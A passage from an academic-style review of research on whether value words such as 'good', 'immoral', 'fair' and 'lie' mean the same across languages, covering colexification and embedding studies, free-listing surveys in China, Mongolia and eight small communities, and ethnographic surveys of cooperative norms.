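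Liang and colleagues combined all the languages into one network of words and senses. "Good" fell into a cluster with "big", "many", "long" and "old", which often have favorable senses. "Bad" fell into a cluster with "small", "black" and "night", which have more unfavorable senses. The clusters suggest that people extend the contrast between good and bad beyond conduct to size and color. But because the network pools all the languages, it could include patterns that are common in only some language families. Liang and colleagues also left out senses that require knowledge of a particular culture to understand, which would make the languages look more alike than they are.

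"Good" and "bad" have no senses in common in the network, and neither do most other pairs of opposites. People who used one word for both "good" and "bad" would constantly misunderstand each other, because both meanings make sense in the same sentences. Colexification therefore misses the close relationship between opposites, while embeddings tend to put them near each other. Neither method fully captures how evaluative words are related.

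### Why the two methods disagree about culture

Youn, Sutton and colleagues (2015) used colexification to argue in *On the universal structure of human lexical semantics* that basic vocabulary has a universal structure. They chose 22 meanings related to the sky and landscape, such as "sun", "water" and "mountain", because the local environment seemed especially likely to affect them. They looked up the words for each meaning in dictionaries of 81 languages from many families and recorded the words' other meanings. In Lakhota, for example, the word for "sun" also means "moon" and "month", while in the southern African language !Xóõ, "sun" is linked to "thirst".

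Across all the languages, the meanings formed three clusters: one for water, one for stone and mountains, and a looser one that included the sky, wind, fire and earth. Youn and colleagues then grouped the languages by region, climate, terrain and whether they had a literary tradition. The groups' networks differed no more than networks from random samples of the languages would. The researchers concluded that the structure comes mainly from universal features of human thought and language use. The study included no value words, so this conclusion does not extend to them.

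But in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (2023), Lewis, Cahill and colleagues used embeddings to examine the same 22 meanings in 35 languages and found that, for 20 of them, geographically closer languages had more similar relations between the words. Thompson and colleagues also measured alignment using colexification and found no significant relationship with cultural similarity. The choice of method therefore explains at least part of the disagreement.

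One reason is that colexification ignores how often people use each meaning. Suppose two languages each have one word for both "sky" and "heaven", but speakers of the first mostly use it to discuss the weather and speakers of the second mostly in prayer. A colexification study will find no difference, while embeddings will put the first word near "cloud" and the second near "God". Dictionaries also list some senses that people no longer use. Youn and colleagues also compared whole groups of languages, so peculiarities of single languages could cancel out.

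Thompson and colleagues consider embeddings the better guide to how people use words. Their measure explained 6.5 times as much of the variation in people's ratings of Dutch and English translations as colexification did. But a word's embedding depends on what people write about as well as on what the word means. If people in a fishing town often write about water and boats, and people in a farming town write about water and fields, "water" will have a different embedding in each town even if both would apply the word to exactly the same things. So there is good evidence that culture affects how people use words, but weaker evidence that it affects their concepts.

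Colexification can also reveal regional differences, as the study of emotions shows. Perhaps people everywhere notice similar resemblances between the sun and the moon but differ more about what anger resembles. If so, the universal structure of landscape words is a poor guide to value words, which are probably more like emotion words in this respect.

### Similar groups of words with different links between them

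Lewis and colleagues used embeddings from Wikipedia and from 38,500 English essays that speakers of the 35 languages wrote for a test of English as a foreign language. Because all the essays were in English and answered the same 28 questions, they did not have to translate any words, and differences in topic were less of a problem. Even so, writers with different first languages used English words in measurably different ways. The differences were smaller among essays with high marks, as one would expect if learners gradually lose the habits of their first language.

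The researchers sorted words into clusters of related meanings, such as foods or body parts. Relations between words in the same cluster were more alike across languages than relations between words in different clusters. So speakers of two languages might agree about which foods are similar but differ in how closely they connect food with family or religion.

This could matter for value words because people apply them to many different subjects. English speakers, for example, call hands, jokes and money "dirty". Two languages might have similar relations among their words for dirt and among their words for wrongdoing, but differ in how closely they connect the two groups. Someone who knew both groups of words in one language might then guess wrongly about how they connect in the other.

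Lewis and colleagues also found that concrete meanings aligned better than abstract ones, contrary to Thompson and colleagues. Lewis and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 words from all levels of concreteness and compared each word with all the others at a similar level. Thompson and colleagues used about 1,000 words from a standard list and compared each word with only its 100 nearest neighbors. When Lewis and colleagues divided their words into ten groups by concreteness, concreteness correlated with alignment at 0.78 for the essays and 0.82 for Wikipedia. Correlations between group averages are usually much stronger than correlations between individual words, so these figures do not mean that concreteness nearly determines how well a word aligns.

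"Injustice" and "democracy" are among their examples of abstract concepts, and most moral words are abstract. If Lewis and colleagues are right, moral words should vary more between languages than words for food or the body do. If Thompson and colleagues are right, abstractness is no reason to expect more variation, and whether the words form a tightly organized system matters more. "Forbidden", "permitted" and "required" arguably form such a system, unlike "cruel", "greedy" and "rude", because whatever is required is permitted and whatever is forbidden is not permitted.

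### Thirteen dimensions and the climate

Languages may be more alike in some aspects of a word's meaning than in others. In *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026) scored 1,016 concepts in 53 languages on 13 dimensions that brain research has linked to processing meaning. Seven concern the senses and bodily movement, and the other six are time, space, number, thought, emotion and social life. For example, they scored "rose" on the color dimension by averaging its closeness to several color words.

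On these dimensions, the average correlation between two languages was about 0.56. It was about 0.40 when the researchers described each concept by its closeness to all the others, and 0.32 when they used only its nearest neighbors. Averaging over several words removes some noise, which might explain part of the improvement. But of 10,000 sets of 13 dimensions made from randomly chosen words, only about 0.5 percent produced correlations as high, so the agreement depends on which dimensions are used. None of the original 13 is specifically evaluative, although some of the difference between "good" and "bad" would presumably appear under emotion.

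Fu and colleagues then asked why some languages were more alike than others. Among the 29 languages with complete data, similar climate was the best predictor, followed by shared linguistic history. Culture and geographical distance had no significant effect of their own. Climate affects what people see, feel and smell, so distant peoples in similar climates might associate words in similar ways without any contact.

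That explanation is plausible for touch or smell, but climate predicted differences on 12 of the 13 dimensions, including thought and social life. Climate may therefore be a proxy for something else, such as farming methods or wealth. The result for culture was also unstable. Culture had a clear effect when the researchers used embeddings based on film and television subtitles as well as Wikipedia.

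They also asked 253 speakers of eight languages to rate 207 basic concepts on the same dimensions. About 66 percent of the variation in the ratings was common to all participants, and only about 4 percent was specific to a language. The speakers agreed much more than the embeddings would suggest, which supports the suspicion that many low alignment scores come from differences between texts. Still, such ratings would not show whether speakers disagree about which acts are bad.

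### Three value words in a group of 59

Wang and colleagues divided their 196 concepts into four groups and found that "Socio-Cultural" concepts corresponded more closely across languages than "Nature & Motion" concepts. This is not evidence about how universal values are, because only "good", "bad" and "correct" are plainly evaluative among the 59 sociocultural concepts. The rest include the numbers from one to five, five colors, "night", "year", "long", "rope", "wash" and "kill". Number and time words also corresponded closely in the study by Thompson and colleagues, so they may account for much of the group's advantage.

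The advantage is also small. Wang and colleagues ranked every pair of concepts in a group by similarity within each language, then correlated the rankings across languages. In mBERT, one of the two language models they used, the average correlation was about 0.13 for the sociocultural group and 0.08 for nature and motion. In the other, XLM-R, the figures were 0.08 and 0.02. In a separate analysis that controlled for English word frequency, the sociocultural group did not differ clearly from words for the body and people in either model.

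### Shared models, translated text and Wikipedia

Wang and colleagues' models, mBERT and XLM-R, also differ from the embeddings in the other studies because each is a single neural network that processes about a hundred languages with the same parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. Thompson and colleagues and Fu and colleagues used separate embeddings for each language. Both mBERT and XLM-R split words into pieces and give each piece the same initial representation in every language. English and French "justice" therefore start with the same representation, whether or not English and French speakers use the word in the same way.

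This could inflate agreement between languages that share spellings through ancestry or borrowing. It also complicates the finding that less closely related languages differ more. The measure of relatedness depends on how alike words sound, and words that sound alike are often spelled alike, so part of the apparent similarity in meaning could be similarity in spelling.

Shared models can also hide agreement, particularly in languages with little training text. More than half of the Javanese words had identical representations in mBERT, so Wang and colleagues excluded the language. They also gave the models each word in isolation. Their list includes "right" as the opposite of "left", but a model given only the word cannot distinguish this sense from "correct" or the "right" to vote.

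Translated text is another source of false agreement. Wikipedia's editors often translate articles from English, and a Welsh translation of an English article about justice will surround the Welsh word for justice mostly with translations of the words around "justice" in the English article. Thompson and colleagues checked their results against subtitles, as did Fu and colleagues, which makes it less likely that the results depend on Wikipedia's style. But many subtitles are translated from the same films, so these checks don't reduce the worry about translation. Texts originally written in each language may cover different subjects, which can make words with the same meaning look different.

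Thompson and colleagues chose words that should be easy to translate, so their scores probably overstate the agreement in whole vocabularies. Lewis and colleagues used machine translation for their Wikipedia analysis, and it may have paired some words that bilingual speakers would not. Both problems are likely to be worse for words such as "chaste" and "honorable", which depend on the customs of particular societies.

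Wikipedia is also an unusual source for studying value words. Its rules require a neutral tone, so its editors rarely call anyone cruel or selfish in their own voice. Moral words appear mostly in articles about philosophy, religion and law, or in reports of criticism. People use these words differently when they scold a child or complain about a neighbor. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparable collections of conversation, fiction or informal writing.

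Even with better texts, how people write about a value can differ from what they apply the word to. Suppose that writers in English and Mandarin both use their words for "immoral" near words for shame, selfishness and corruption. The alignment would be high even if only Mandarin speakers applied their word to spitting in the street. Researchers have to ask speakers about particular acts to find where the two words' boundaries lie.

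## Asking speakers what counts as immoral

Researchers can ask speakers for examples of acts that a value word covers, or give them a list of acts and ask whether the word fits each one. The two methods produce very different answers, even for the same word in the same country, so the evidence that "immoral" lacks an equivalent in Chinese or Mongolian depends partly on which question people answered.

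### What free-listing measures

Free-listing is an interview method in which people name all the examples of a category that come to mind. Anthropologists have used it to study plants, illnesses and romantic love. Because participants supply the examples, the researcher does not have to decide in advance which acts matter. Participants may name spitting, for example, where a Western psychologist might have asked mostly about thefts and assaults.

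Researchers often summarize the lists with Smith's *S*, a measure of salience, or how readily an example comes to mind. An example in position *k* on a list of *n* items scores:

(*n* + 1 − *k*)/*n*

In a list of five items, the first scores 1, the second 0.8 and the last 0.2. An item's *S* is its average score across all participants, with a score of 0 for anyone who left it out.

An act can have a low *S* and still belong to the category. Few English speakers would mention the kiwi in a list of birds, but most would agree that it is one. Similarly, when Dranseika and colleagues asked 58 Chinese people for examples of *bu hefa* (illegal) behavior, 88 percent mentioned stealing but only 33 percent mentioned killing. The other 67 percent presumably also knew that murder is illegal.

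Salience also seems to depend on the wording of the question. Buchtel and colleagues asked students to complete the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…". In Vancouver, killing made up 8 percent of the 119 examples, so at most about ten of the 83 students mentioned it. Dranseika and colleagues instead asked Americans to list at least five immoral actions or behaviors, and 82 percent listed killing. Some of the difference might be because the American participants were older and came from an online platform. But a question about "that person" also prompts people to think of someone they might know, who is unlikely to have murdered anyone.

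### "Immoral" in Beijing, Hong Kong and the West

The sentence-completion study included 609 students in five cities. Shanghai students most often mentioned littering and spitting, while Beijing students most often mentioned neglecting duties to parents, breaking rules of public conduct, betraying others and adultery. Students in Vancouver and Melbourne most often mentioned stealing. How often students mentioned each of the 46 kinds of behavior correlated at 0.89 between Vancouver and Melbourne, but only 0.17 between Vancouver and Beijing, and only 0.46 even between Beijing and Shanghai.

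Buchtel and colleagues gave 480 other students a list of 26 common examples to find out whether people would apply the word to acts they had not thought of themselves. Students labelled each one "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" or "not wrong at all". The earlier figures for spitting and killing come from this study. The table gives the percentage who chose "immoral" (*bu daode* in the Chinese version) for these and some other acts.

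| Act | Canada and Australia | Hong Kong | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a person | 81 | 75 | 42 |
| Stealing | 83 | 72 | 56 |
| Cheating on a spouse | 83 | 92 | 79 |
| Betraying a friend | 68 | 80 | 79 |
| Disrespecting one's parents | 30 | 59 | 74 |
| Spitting in the street | 11 | 42 | 70 |
| Casual sex with many people | 17 | 76 | 64 |
| Talking and laughing loudly in public | 2 | 14 | 60 |

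The groups largely agree about adultery and, to a lesser extent, betrayal, so the words overlap more than the contrast between spitting and killing suggests. Hong Kong students often fell between the other two groups, although they saw the same Chinese word as the Beijing students. Buchtel and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from culture and not merely from the Chinese word chosen. But the same word can cover different things in different places, as "football" does in Britain and the United States. Hong Kong's schools have long mixed Confucian, Christian and liberal teaching, which could have changed how people there use *bu daode*. Either way, the category's boundary depends on a community's history, as one would expect if the category is conventional.

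In a third study, 128 Americans and 315 mainland Chinese also rated how harmful and how uncivilized each act was. The two groups largely agreed about which acts were harmful, with their average ratings correlating at 0.80. But harmfulness was more closely related to which acts Americans called immoral than to which acts the Chinese did. Among Americans, the share who called an act immoral correlated at 0.92 with its harmfulness and 0.75 with its incivility. Among the Chinese, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.83.

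As in the container experiment, the two groups seem to see a similar range, at least for harm, but divide it differently. However, acts can be alike in ways other than harm, and nobody asked the participants to sort the acts by overall similarity.

The results for incivility are harder to interpret, because "uncivilized" needs translating too. American and Chinese ratings of incivility correlated at only 0.14. Americans tended to call harmful acts uncivilized. They rated killing about 5 out of 6 for incivility, while Chinese participants rated it about 4. If the Chinese words for "immoral" and "uncivilized" mean nearly the same thing, a high correlation between the two ratings does not explain why people call an act *bu daode*. It may only show that people use two similar words in similar ways.

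### The search for a better translation

Dranseika and colleagues tested how similar the Chinese words *bu daode* ("immoral") and *bu wenming* ("uncultured") are. They asked 349 people in the United States, China and Lithuania to list either immoral or uncultured behaviors. Being loud, littering and spitting were the three most common examples for both Chinese words, and 12 acts were in the top 20 for both. The American lists of immoral and uncultured acts shared only stealing and fighting. Killing was the most common American example of immorality, but only one of the 57 Chinese participants who listed *bu daode* acts mentioned it.

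The English comparison is not entirely fair, because "uncultured" is an odd word for bad behavior. When asked for examples of it, Americans named farting, nose-picking and burping. "Uncivilized" might have produced more overlap, since Americans in the study by Buchtel and colleagues tended to rate immoral acts as uncivilized. The Lithuanian results mostly remove this worry. Lithuanians' most common examples of uncultured behavior were swearing, spitting, being loud and littering, much like the Chinese ones. But their most common examples of immorality were lying, stealing and killing, and the two lists shared only five of their top 20 items. Lithuanian speakers therefore notice much the same bad manners as Chinese speakers but classify them as uncultured rather than immoral.

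Researchers may have chosen the wrong Chinese word, so Dranseika and colleagues tried two others. They asked 52 people about *bu lunli*, which some Chinese academics use for "unethical", and 58 about *bu hefa*.

The most common examples of *bu lunli* were insulting people and fighting, followed by spitting, adultery and neglecting one's duties to parents. *Lunli* originally referred to the pattern of human relationships, and many of the examples concern family members or other identifiable victims. Only stealing and adultery also appeared in the American top ten for "immoral".

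*Bu hefa* came closer. Its top five examples included stealing, rape, killing and cheating, all of which were also in the American top five. But it means "illegal", and people also listed traffic offenses and tax evasion. Dranseika and colleagues consider two explanations for the match. The match may be an accident, since laws everywhere prohibit the gravest wrongs. Or the modern Western idea of morality may be modeled on law, as the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1958.

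None of the three Chinese words matches "immoral". English speakers can use "immoral" for an offense against public decency, a betrayal within a family or a serious crime, while each Chinese word brings mainly one of these to mind. This is good evidence that no single Chinese word can translate "immoral" in every sentence. It is weaker evidence about which acts each word can describe, because many Beijing students accepted *bu daode* for killing when they saw killing on a list, though hardly anyone had offered it as an example.

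Dranseika and colleagues would settle for a claim about what words mean, but they also think their results bear on concepts. They point out that psychologists have long used free lists to study how people represent categories, and they cite Machery's argument that a basic distinction would have a word in every language. The lists show which examples are typical, but people can agree about a category's limits and still differ about its typical members. For example, people who live among sparrows and people who live among penguins might agree on which animals are birds but differ on which birds are typical.

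### A Mongolian word made to mean "moral"

Mongolian had no term corresponding to "morality" before the Soviet era. According to Berniūnas (2019), in *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"*, people coined *yos surtakhuun* early in that era to translate the European notion, which reached Mongolia through Russian. *Yos* is an old word for rule, custom or etiquette, and covers matters such as how to enter a tent or hold a knife. *Surtakhuun* means roughly "things that have been taught". The phrase now appears in news interviews and children's books. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.)

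Berniūnas asked 95 people in Mongolia, mostly students, to list behaviors that were either *yos surtakhuun* or its opposite. The most common positive example was respect (41 percent), and the most common negative one was disrespect (33 percent). Other negative examples included lying (16 percent), being a burden or nuisance to others (16 percent) and being uncultured (14 percent). Only two people mentioned killing, which had a salience of 0.015, compared with 0.657 on the American lists of immoral acts.

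The Mongolian phrase is an interesting test because it began as a translation of "morality". If people everywhere already had a separate category of moral norms, Mongolians might have used the new phrase for that category. Instead, the phrase seems to have taken on the associations of *yos*, a familiar word for custom that it contains. This fits the view that the moral domain is conventional. But Mongolians might have a separate moral category and still think first of respect when they hear a phrase containing *yos*.

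The lists also mix broad and narrow answers. "Disrespect" can cover many acts, and a Mongolian acquaintance told Berniūnas that lying is one way of showing it. Americans listed killing, rape, violence and child abuse separately, although "harm" would have covered them all. A broad answer will come up more often than a narrow one because it covers more offenses. Each list had only about three items, perhaps because the task came at the end of a longer questionnaire. Berniūnas says herders and older people may give different answers.

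Berniūnas concludes that the word "moral" is too culturally biased for cross-cultural research. That seems reasonable for questionnaires that rely on a dictionary translation. The lists did not test whether Mongolians distinguish grave wrongs from bad manners, so we can't conclude that Mongolians lack that distinction.

### Too grave for the word

The Beijing students did not think killing was acceptable. Buchtel and colleagues report that the 58 percent who did not call it *bu daode* all chose "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word". They suggest that these students saw killing as a matter for the law and too extreme for morality. In the Confucian tradition, people show good character in small daily actions, while criminal law deals with those who have no interest in virtue.

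"Too extreme" could mean two things. *Bu daode* may work like "warm". Boiling water is warm, but nobody would call it that, because a stronger word is available. In the same way, killing would be *bu daode*, but people would avoid saying so because it sounds like an understatement. Or *bu daode* may work more like "rude", which doesn't ordinarily apply to murder, however bad murder is. It would then describe a different kind of wrong, one that doesn't include killing. The option that "immoral isn't the best word" fits both readings, so we cannot tell from the study which is right.

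Beijing students chose *bu daode* most often for reading someone's diary without permission (83 percent), betraying a friend and adultery, none of which is normally a matter for the police. They chose it less often for stealing, and only 15 percent chose it as the best description of going against the laws of one's government. The pattern seems to reflect a division between law and character more than a rule about severity, since betrayal and adultery are serious too. Corruption is the exception, since 66 percent called it *bu daode* even though it is a crime.

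A better study would leave out the disputed words at first, as Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika (2019) did with 566 participants, mostly students, in northeastern China. Each participant read three short scenarios and said whether the act in each was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if their society and the people they respected approved of it, and whether it would still be wrong in a country where everyone approved. The researchers counted answering yes to all three questions about an act as a strong conviction.

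By this standard, 91 percent had a strong conviction about killing a squirrel, 87 percent about spitting, 72 percent about cheating in an exam and 48 percent about being loud on a bus. Many Chinese participants therefore treated spitting as more than a breach of local etiquette, even though they never saw the word *daode*. This makes it unlikely that the difference between *bu daode* and "immoral" is only a translator's mistake. *Moralization East and West* compares such judgements among Chinese, Americans and Lithuanians. Dranseika and colleagues report that the Chinese participants responded this way to typical breaches of convention more often than the Americans did.

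But none of the 21 scenarios in the Chinese study involved killing a person. Three yes-or-no questions also can't show whether people consider spitting nearly as bad as murder, because someone could answer yes to all three for both.

To settle the matter, researchers could ask people in several countries about the same acts, ranging from littering to murder. Participants would first sort the acts by similarity and say how bad each was, whether anyone could permit it and how others should respond. They would see words from their own language, such as *bu daode*, *bu hefa* or "immoral", only after finishing these tasks. They would then judge separately whether each word was true of an act and whether it was a natural thing to say, instead of choosing the best word.

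If Chinese participants said that calling murder *bu daode* was true but too weak, like calling boiling water "warm", much of the contrast with "immoral" would be a matter of emphasis. If they called it false, the two words would cover different acts. If Chinese and English speakers sorted the acts differently or disagreed about punishment, the difference would go beyond vocabulary. The acts should include harmful ones that are legal and harmless ones that are illegal, so that the researchers can separate the influence of harm from that of law.

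### Good and bad people in eight communities

Another way to avoid the word "moral" is to ask about good and bad, which are easier to translate. In *The Cognitive and Cultural Foundations of Moral Behavior*, Purzycki, Pisor and colleagues asked more than 600 people in eight communities to list up to five behaviors that make someone a good person and up to five that make someone a bad one. The participants included Hadza foragers in Tanzania, gardeners in Vanuatu and city residents in the Tyva Republic in Russia. The table gives the most salient answer in each community, leaving out general ones such as "has a good heart".

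| Community | Good person | Bad person |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal Tanna, Vanuatu | Generous | Theft |
| Inland Tanna, Vanuatu | Hospitable | Theft |
| Yasawa, Fiji | Goes to church | Theft |
| Lovu, Fiji | Honest | Theft |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Loving | Murder |
| Mauritius | Speaks well | Violence |
| Tyva Republic, Russia | Honest | Dishonesty |
| Marajó, Brazil | Helpful | Ignorance or arrogance |

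Across all the communities, the most salient good behaviors were generosity, helpfulness and honesty. The most salient bad ones were theft, dishonesty and violence, followed by drug and alcohol use. Theft came first or was fairly salient in every community except Marajó. Even so, only 235 of the 650 people who listed bad behaviors mentioned theft.

Theft also appears on the Chinese and Mongolian lists, though further down, so it is one of the better candidates for an idea of wrongdoing that different cultures converge on. People who live very differently seem to object to others taking their things. But the lists do not show whether they agree about what belongs to whom. For example, communities might disagree about whether a forager who takes meat from a neighbor's camp is a thief or a guest.

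The communities agree more about vices than virtues. Theft comes first in four of the eight, while no virtue comes first in more than two. This fits the dictionary evidence, in which stinginess and deceit recur more reliably than generosity and honesty. But the sample is small, and Purzycki and colleagues translated all the answers into English before one researcher grouped them. In some languages, "theft" may stand for several local words that English speakers would not have combined.

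The English version of the question also combined several ideas in the phrase "a good/virtuous/moral person", which would be hard to express in communities with no word for "moral", such as the Tsimane of Bolivia. In an earlier experiment there, researchers who wanted to ask about the morally correct way to divide some money used a Tsimane word for appropriate behavior instead. A person can behave appropriately for reasons of manners, law or prudence, so asking about good people shows what a community admires but not whether it separates morality from these other concerns.

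Purzycki and colleagues also checked whether the lists were connected to behavior. Participants divided 30 coins between a cup for themselves or someone in their community and a cup for a stranger far away, following a rule based on rolls of a die. Nobody was watching, so they could easily cheat. People who had listed honesty or dishonesty followed the rule slightly more often, although participants' religious beliefs predicted their behavior better. The lists are therefore related to behavior, but they are little help in predicting what any one person will do.

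### "Fair"

"Fair" has a narrower meaning than "good", and researchers often treat it as universal. Berniūnas, for example, recommends that psychologists speak of an evolved sense of fairness instead of an evolved sense of morality. If Wierzbicka is right that fairness is an Anglo concept, this recommendation only replaces one English word with another.

The experimental economist Bart Wilson has drawn on Wierzbicka's work to criticize economists who explain people's choices by a taste for fairness. Many of them rely on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. People often refuse small offers, and economists often say this is because the offers are unfair. But a refusal shows only that someone would rather have nothing than accept, perhaps because they are angry, feel insulted or are following a local rule about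 gifts.

The free lists from the eight communities have a similar problem. The participants said that good people share. Purzycki and colleagues classify generosity and helpfulness under "fairness/reciprocity", a label they took from moral foundations theory, and say that this kind of answer is the most salient. But English speakers distinguish generosity from fairness. A shopkeeper who charges everyone the marked price is fair without being generous, and a grandmother who gives all her money to one grandchild is generous but arguably unfair.

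Berniūnas and colleagues come closer to testing the idea itself. They gave 85 of the Chinese students in their study scenarios about cheating in an exam, cutting corners at work and cheating at cards. The students rated how far they agreed that each act ignored other people's interests and was unfair. They agreed fairly strongly about the exam (5.6 out of 7 on average), but agreed just as strongly that the cheating was uncultured. Across the three scenarios, only the ratings for "uncultured" predicted how many of the acts a student would condemn regardless of what other people thought.

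The students may still have cared about fairness. The statement they rated combined unfairness with ignoring people's interests, and an act can ignore people's interests without being unfair. Also, when students give several reasons similar ratings, small differences may make one reason seem a better predictor than another. When all the scenarios were analyzed together, fairness did help predict people's convictions. The study therefore gives some evidence that Chinese speakers object to cheating, but not that they have a concept that covers the same cases as English "fair".

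Vocabulary is inconclusive here too. German speakers borrowed the word *fair* from English, which suggests that they found it useful and had no exact equivalent. But Spanish children who complain that something *no es justo* often seem to have the same grievance as English children who say "it's not fair". *Justo* also covers much of what English speakers call "just", so Spanish speakers may use one word for complaints that English speakers divide between two.

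English speakers call it unfair to break the rules of a game, to give one child a bigger slice of cake and to promote a lazy worker over a diligent one. To test Wierzbicka's view, researchers could vary rule-breaking, unequal shares and undeserved rewards separately, and ask speakers of other languages which combinations they would describe with their nearest word to "unfair". If the same combinations recurred in unrelated languages, the languages would seem to converge on a concept of fairness, even without an exact translation. If some languages grouped broken rules with rudeness and unequal shares with stinginess, her case would be much stronger. Linguists have already used this kind of design to study the word "lie".

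### "Lie"

In 1981, the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay proposed that in a typical lie, the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. According to *Indonesians do not believe in lying* (Adha, 2020), Coleman and Kay wrote eight stories to cover every combination of these three elements. Readers said whether the character had lied and how sure they were that others would agree, and the researchers converted the answers to a seven-point scale.

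In one story, a child who wants to avoid a math test tells her mother she is sick, then discovers that she is. She believed her statement was false and meant to deceive, but it was true. In another, a nurse who has mixed up two patients' charts gives a doctor false information that she believes. Researchers can estimate how much each element matters by comparing stories that differ in particular elements. English speakers gave the most weight to whether the speaker believed the statement was false, then to intent to deceive, and the least to whether it was actually false, according to a passage from the study quoted on hellog (2016), a blog on the history of English.

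Speakers of Arabic in Mecca and of Spanish in Ecuador and Madrid also gave the most weight to belief. A Hungarian study reported that intent mattered most, but Adha reanalyzed the results and concluded that belief did. Together, these findings gave some reason to think the English pattern was universal.

Adha then gave translated versions of the eight stories to 120 Indonesian speakers online, with small changes such as replacing golf with chess. For the Indonesian word *bohong*, whether the statement was false mattered more than whether the speaker believed it was false.

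Danziger's *On trying and lying* (2010) reports a more striking departure among the Mopan Maya of Central America. The philosopher Paul Grice thought that speakers normally try not to say what they believe to be false, so honesty depends on what they are trying to do. According to Danziger's abstract, quoted on the blog The Grice Club (2011), the Mopan condemn a falsehood as lying whether or not the speaker knew it was false. If so, they would presumably call the nurse's innocent mistake a lie, though most English speakers would not.

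The Mopan evidence comes from ethnography, so it isn't directly comparable with scores from the eight stories. People may blame someone for an honest mistake because they expect speakers to check their facts, even if they don't consider the mistake the same kind of act as deceit. It would help to know whether the Mopan have another word for deceit, and whether they punish a deceiver more than someone who was honestly mistaken.

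English usage is also less settled than the 1981 result implies. Adha cites later work concluding that the ordinary meaning of "lie" requires a false statement. On that view, the child who turned out to be sick only thought she was lying. If English speakers disagree about such cases, the contrast with Indonesian may be smaller than it looks.

The disagreements are about stories with only some of the three elements of a lie. Adha considered the story with all three, in which a man eats a cake and denies it, an obvious lie, and excluded anyone who didn't call it one. But he excluded only 18 people for wrong answers to this story or the one with none of the elements, so at least 85 percent called the obvious lie a lie. Deceit is also one of the nine concepts that Wood and colleagues found in all 13 languages they studied. As with color, speakers of different languages seem to agree on the central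 cases but draw the boundaries differently.

Some languages may not have a word centered on the obvious lie. Peeters (2018), in *(White) lies and (pieux) mensonges*, calls it a myth that lying is a universal category and notes that Bislama, a creole spoken in Vanuatu, has no strict equivalent of "lie", although much of its vocabulary comes from English. If a word covered pretending, joking and being mistaken as well as lying, it would still apply to the man who denied eating the cake, but his denial would be a clear case of the word and not the most typical one. Researchers would have to ask Bislama speakers for the best example, as Kay and his colleagues did with colors, to find out whether their category has the same center as the English one or only shares some of its members.

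## Moral judgements and norms behind the words

Speakers of English, Mandarin and Spanish named containers differently but largely agreed about which ones were alike. Value words could follow the same pattern. Mongolians who hear *yos surtakhuun* think first of respect, and Chinese speakers who hear *bu daode* think of spitting, but both may object to much the same acts as English speakers. Researchers have tested this by reading descriptions of how communities live and by asking people to judge particular acts.

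Two communities can easily agree that theft is wrong without agreeing about what kind of wrong it is or what would outweigh it. They share a norm if both condemn theft. They share a category if both also group theft with the same other offenses and treat that group differently from, say, bad manners. They share a priority if both would excuse a starving man who stole bread.

### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

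The broadest evidence about norms comes from anthropologists' descriptions of communities. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, used them to test a theory they call morality as cooperation. According to the theory, moral rules are solutions to recurring problems in which everyone can gain by cooperating. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, describes several such problems. People who exchange favors need protection from those who take without giving back. Two people who want the same field can avoid a fight if the weaker one gives way, they divide the field, or whoever had it first keeps it.

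Curry and colleagues used these problems to predict that every society would consider seven kinds of conduct good: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property. They looked for them in 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. The archive's compilers had chosen these societies from six world regions to reduce Galton's problem. A trained ethnographer with a working knowledge of the language had lived in each one for more than a year.

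The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and recorded whether each presented any of the seven behaviors as good or bad. They found 962 such judgements, and 961 were favorable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated.

This near-unanimity is less impressive than it looks, because coders counted the mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval. An ethnographer's choice of English phrase could therefore determine how a society was coded. The categories are also broad. Property included not stealing "from your group at least", so a people who raided their neighbors' cattle could still count as respecting property. Curry and colleagues also noticed considerable variation in who could own what, and in some societies people could own other people. The shared norm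 is therefore something like not taking certain things from certain people.

The evidence for fairness is much weaker. Curry and colleagues found approval of it in only nine societies, compared with 54 for property. By the same arithmetic as for the 12 dictionaries, agreement among nine societies is compatible with as few as 72 percent of all societies approving of fair division. For property, the corresponding figure is 95 percent.

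Fairness was also the behavior on which the coders disagreed most. An independent coder included ordinary sharing, while Curry and colleagues included only sharing that settled or prevented a dispute. They say the ethnographies contained plenty of praise for sharing and generosity. The low count for fairness somewhat supports Wierzbicka's suspicion that fairness is less widespread than English speakers assume, but the narrow definition would have produced a low count anyway.

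The theory is hard to refute as an account of all morality. It is compatible with people condemning a cooperative act that interferes with a larger form of cooperation. In a published comment, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban offered the Indian prohibition on killing cows as a moral norm unrelated to cooperation. Curry and colleagues replied that people may regard the cow as a mother, which would place the prohibition in the theory's family category. The psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people everywhere also care about sex and the treatment of the dead.

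The ethnographers did not describe any of the 60 societies as generally considering it bad to help relatives or respect property. This narrower finding does not depend on the theory. It is evidence of shared norms but not of a shared category, because the researchers did not ask whether each society separated these seven kinds of conduct from etiquette, religion or law.

### Counting moral words in 256 societies

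*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the survey by computer. The researchers listed English words for each of the seven kinds of conduct and its opposite, such as "clan" for family and "bandit" for violations of property. They expanded the lists with a database of related words, removed irrelevant ones, and counted how often the rest appeared in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics from 256 societies. They then used the earlier human judgements to estimate which paragraphs were really about each kind of conduct. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found each kind of conduct.

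| Conduct | Human readers, 60 societies | Word count, same 60 | Word count, 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 90 | 85 | 76 |
| Helping relatives | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Helping one's group | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Returning favors | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Deferring to superiors | 58 | 92 | 81 |
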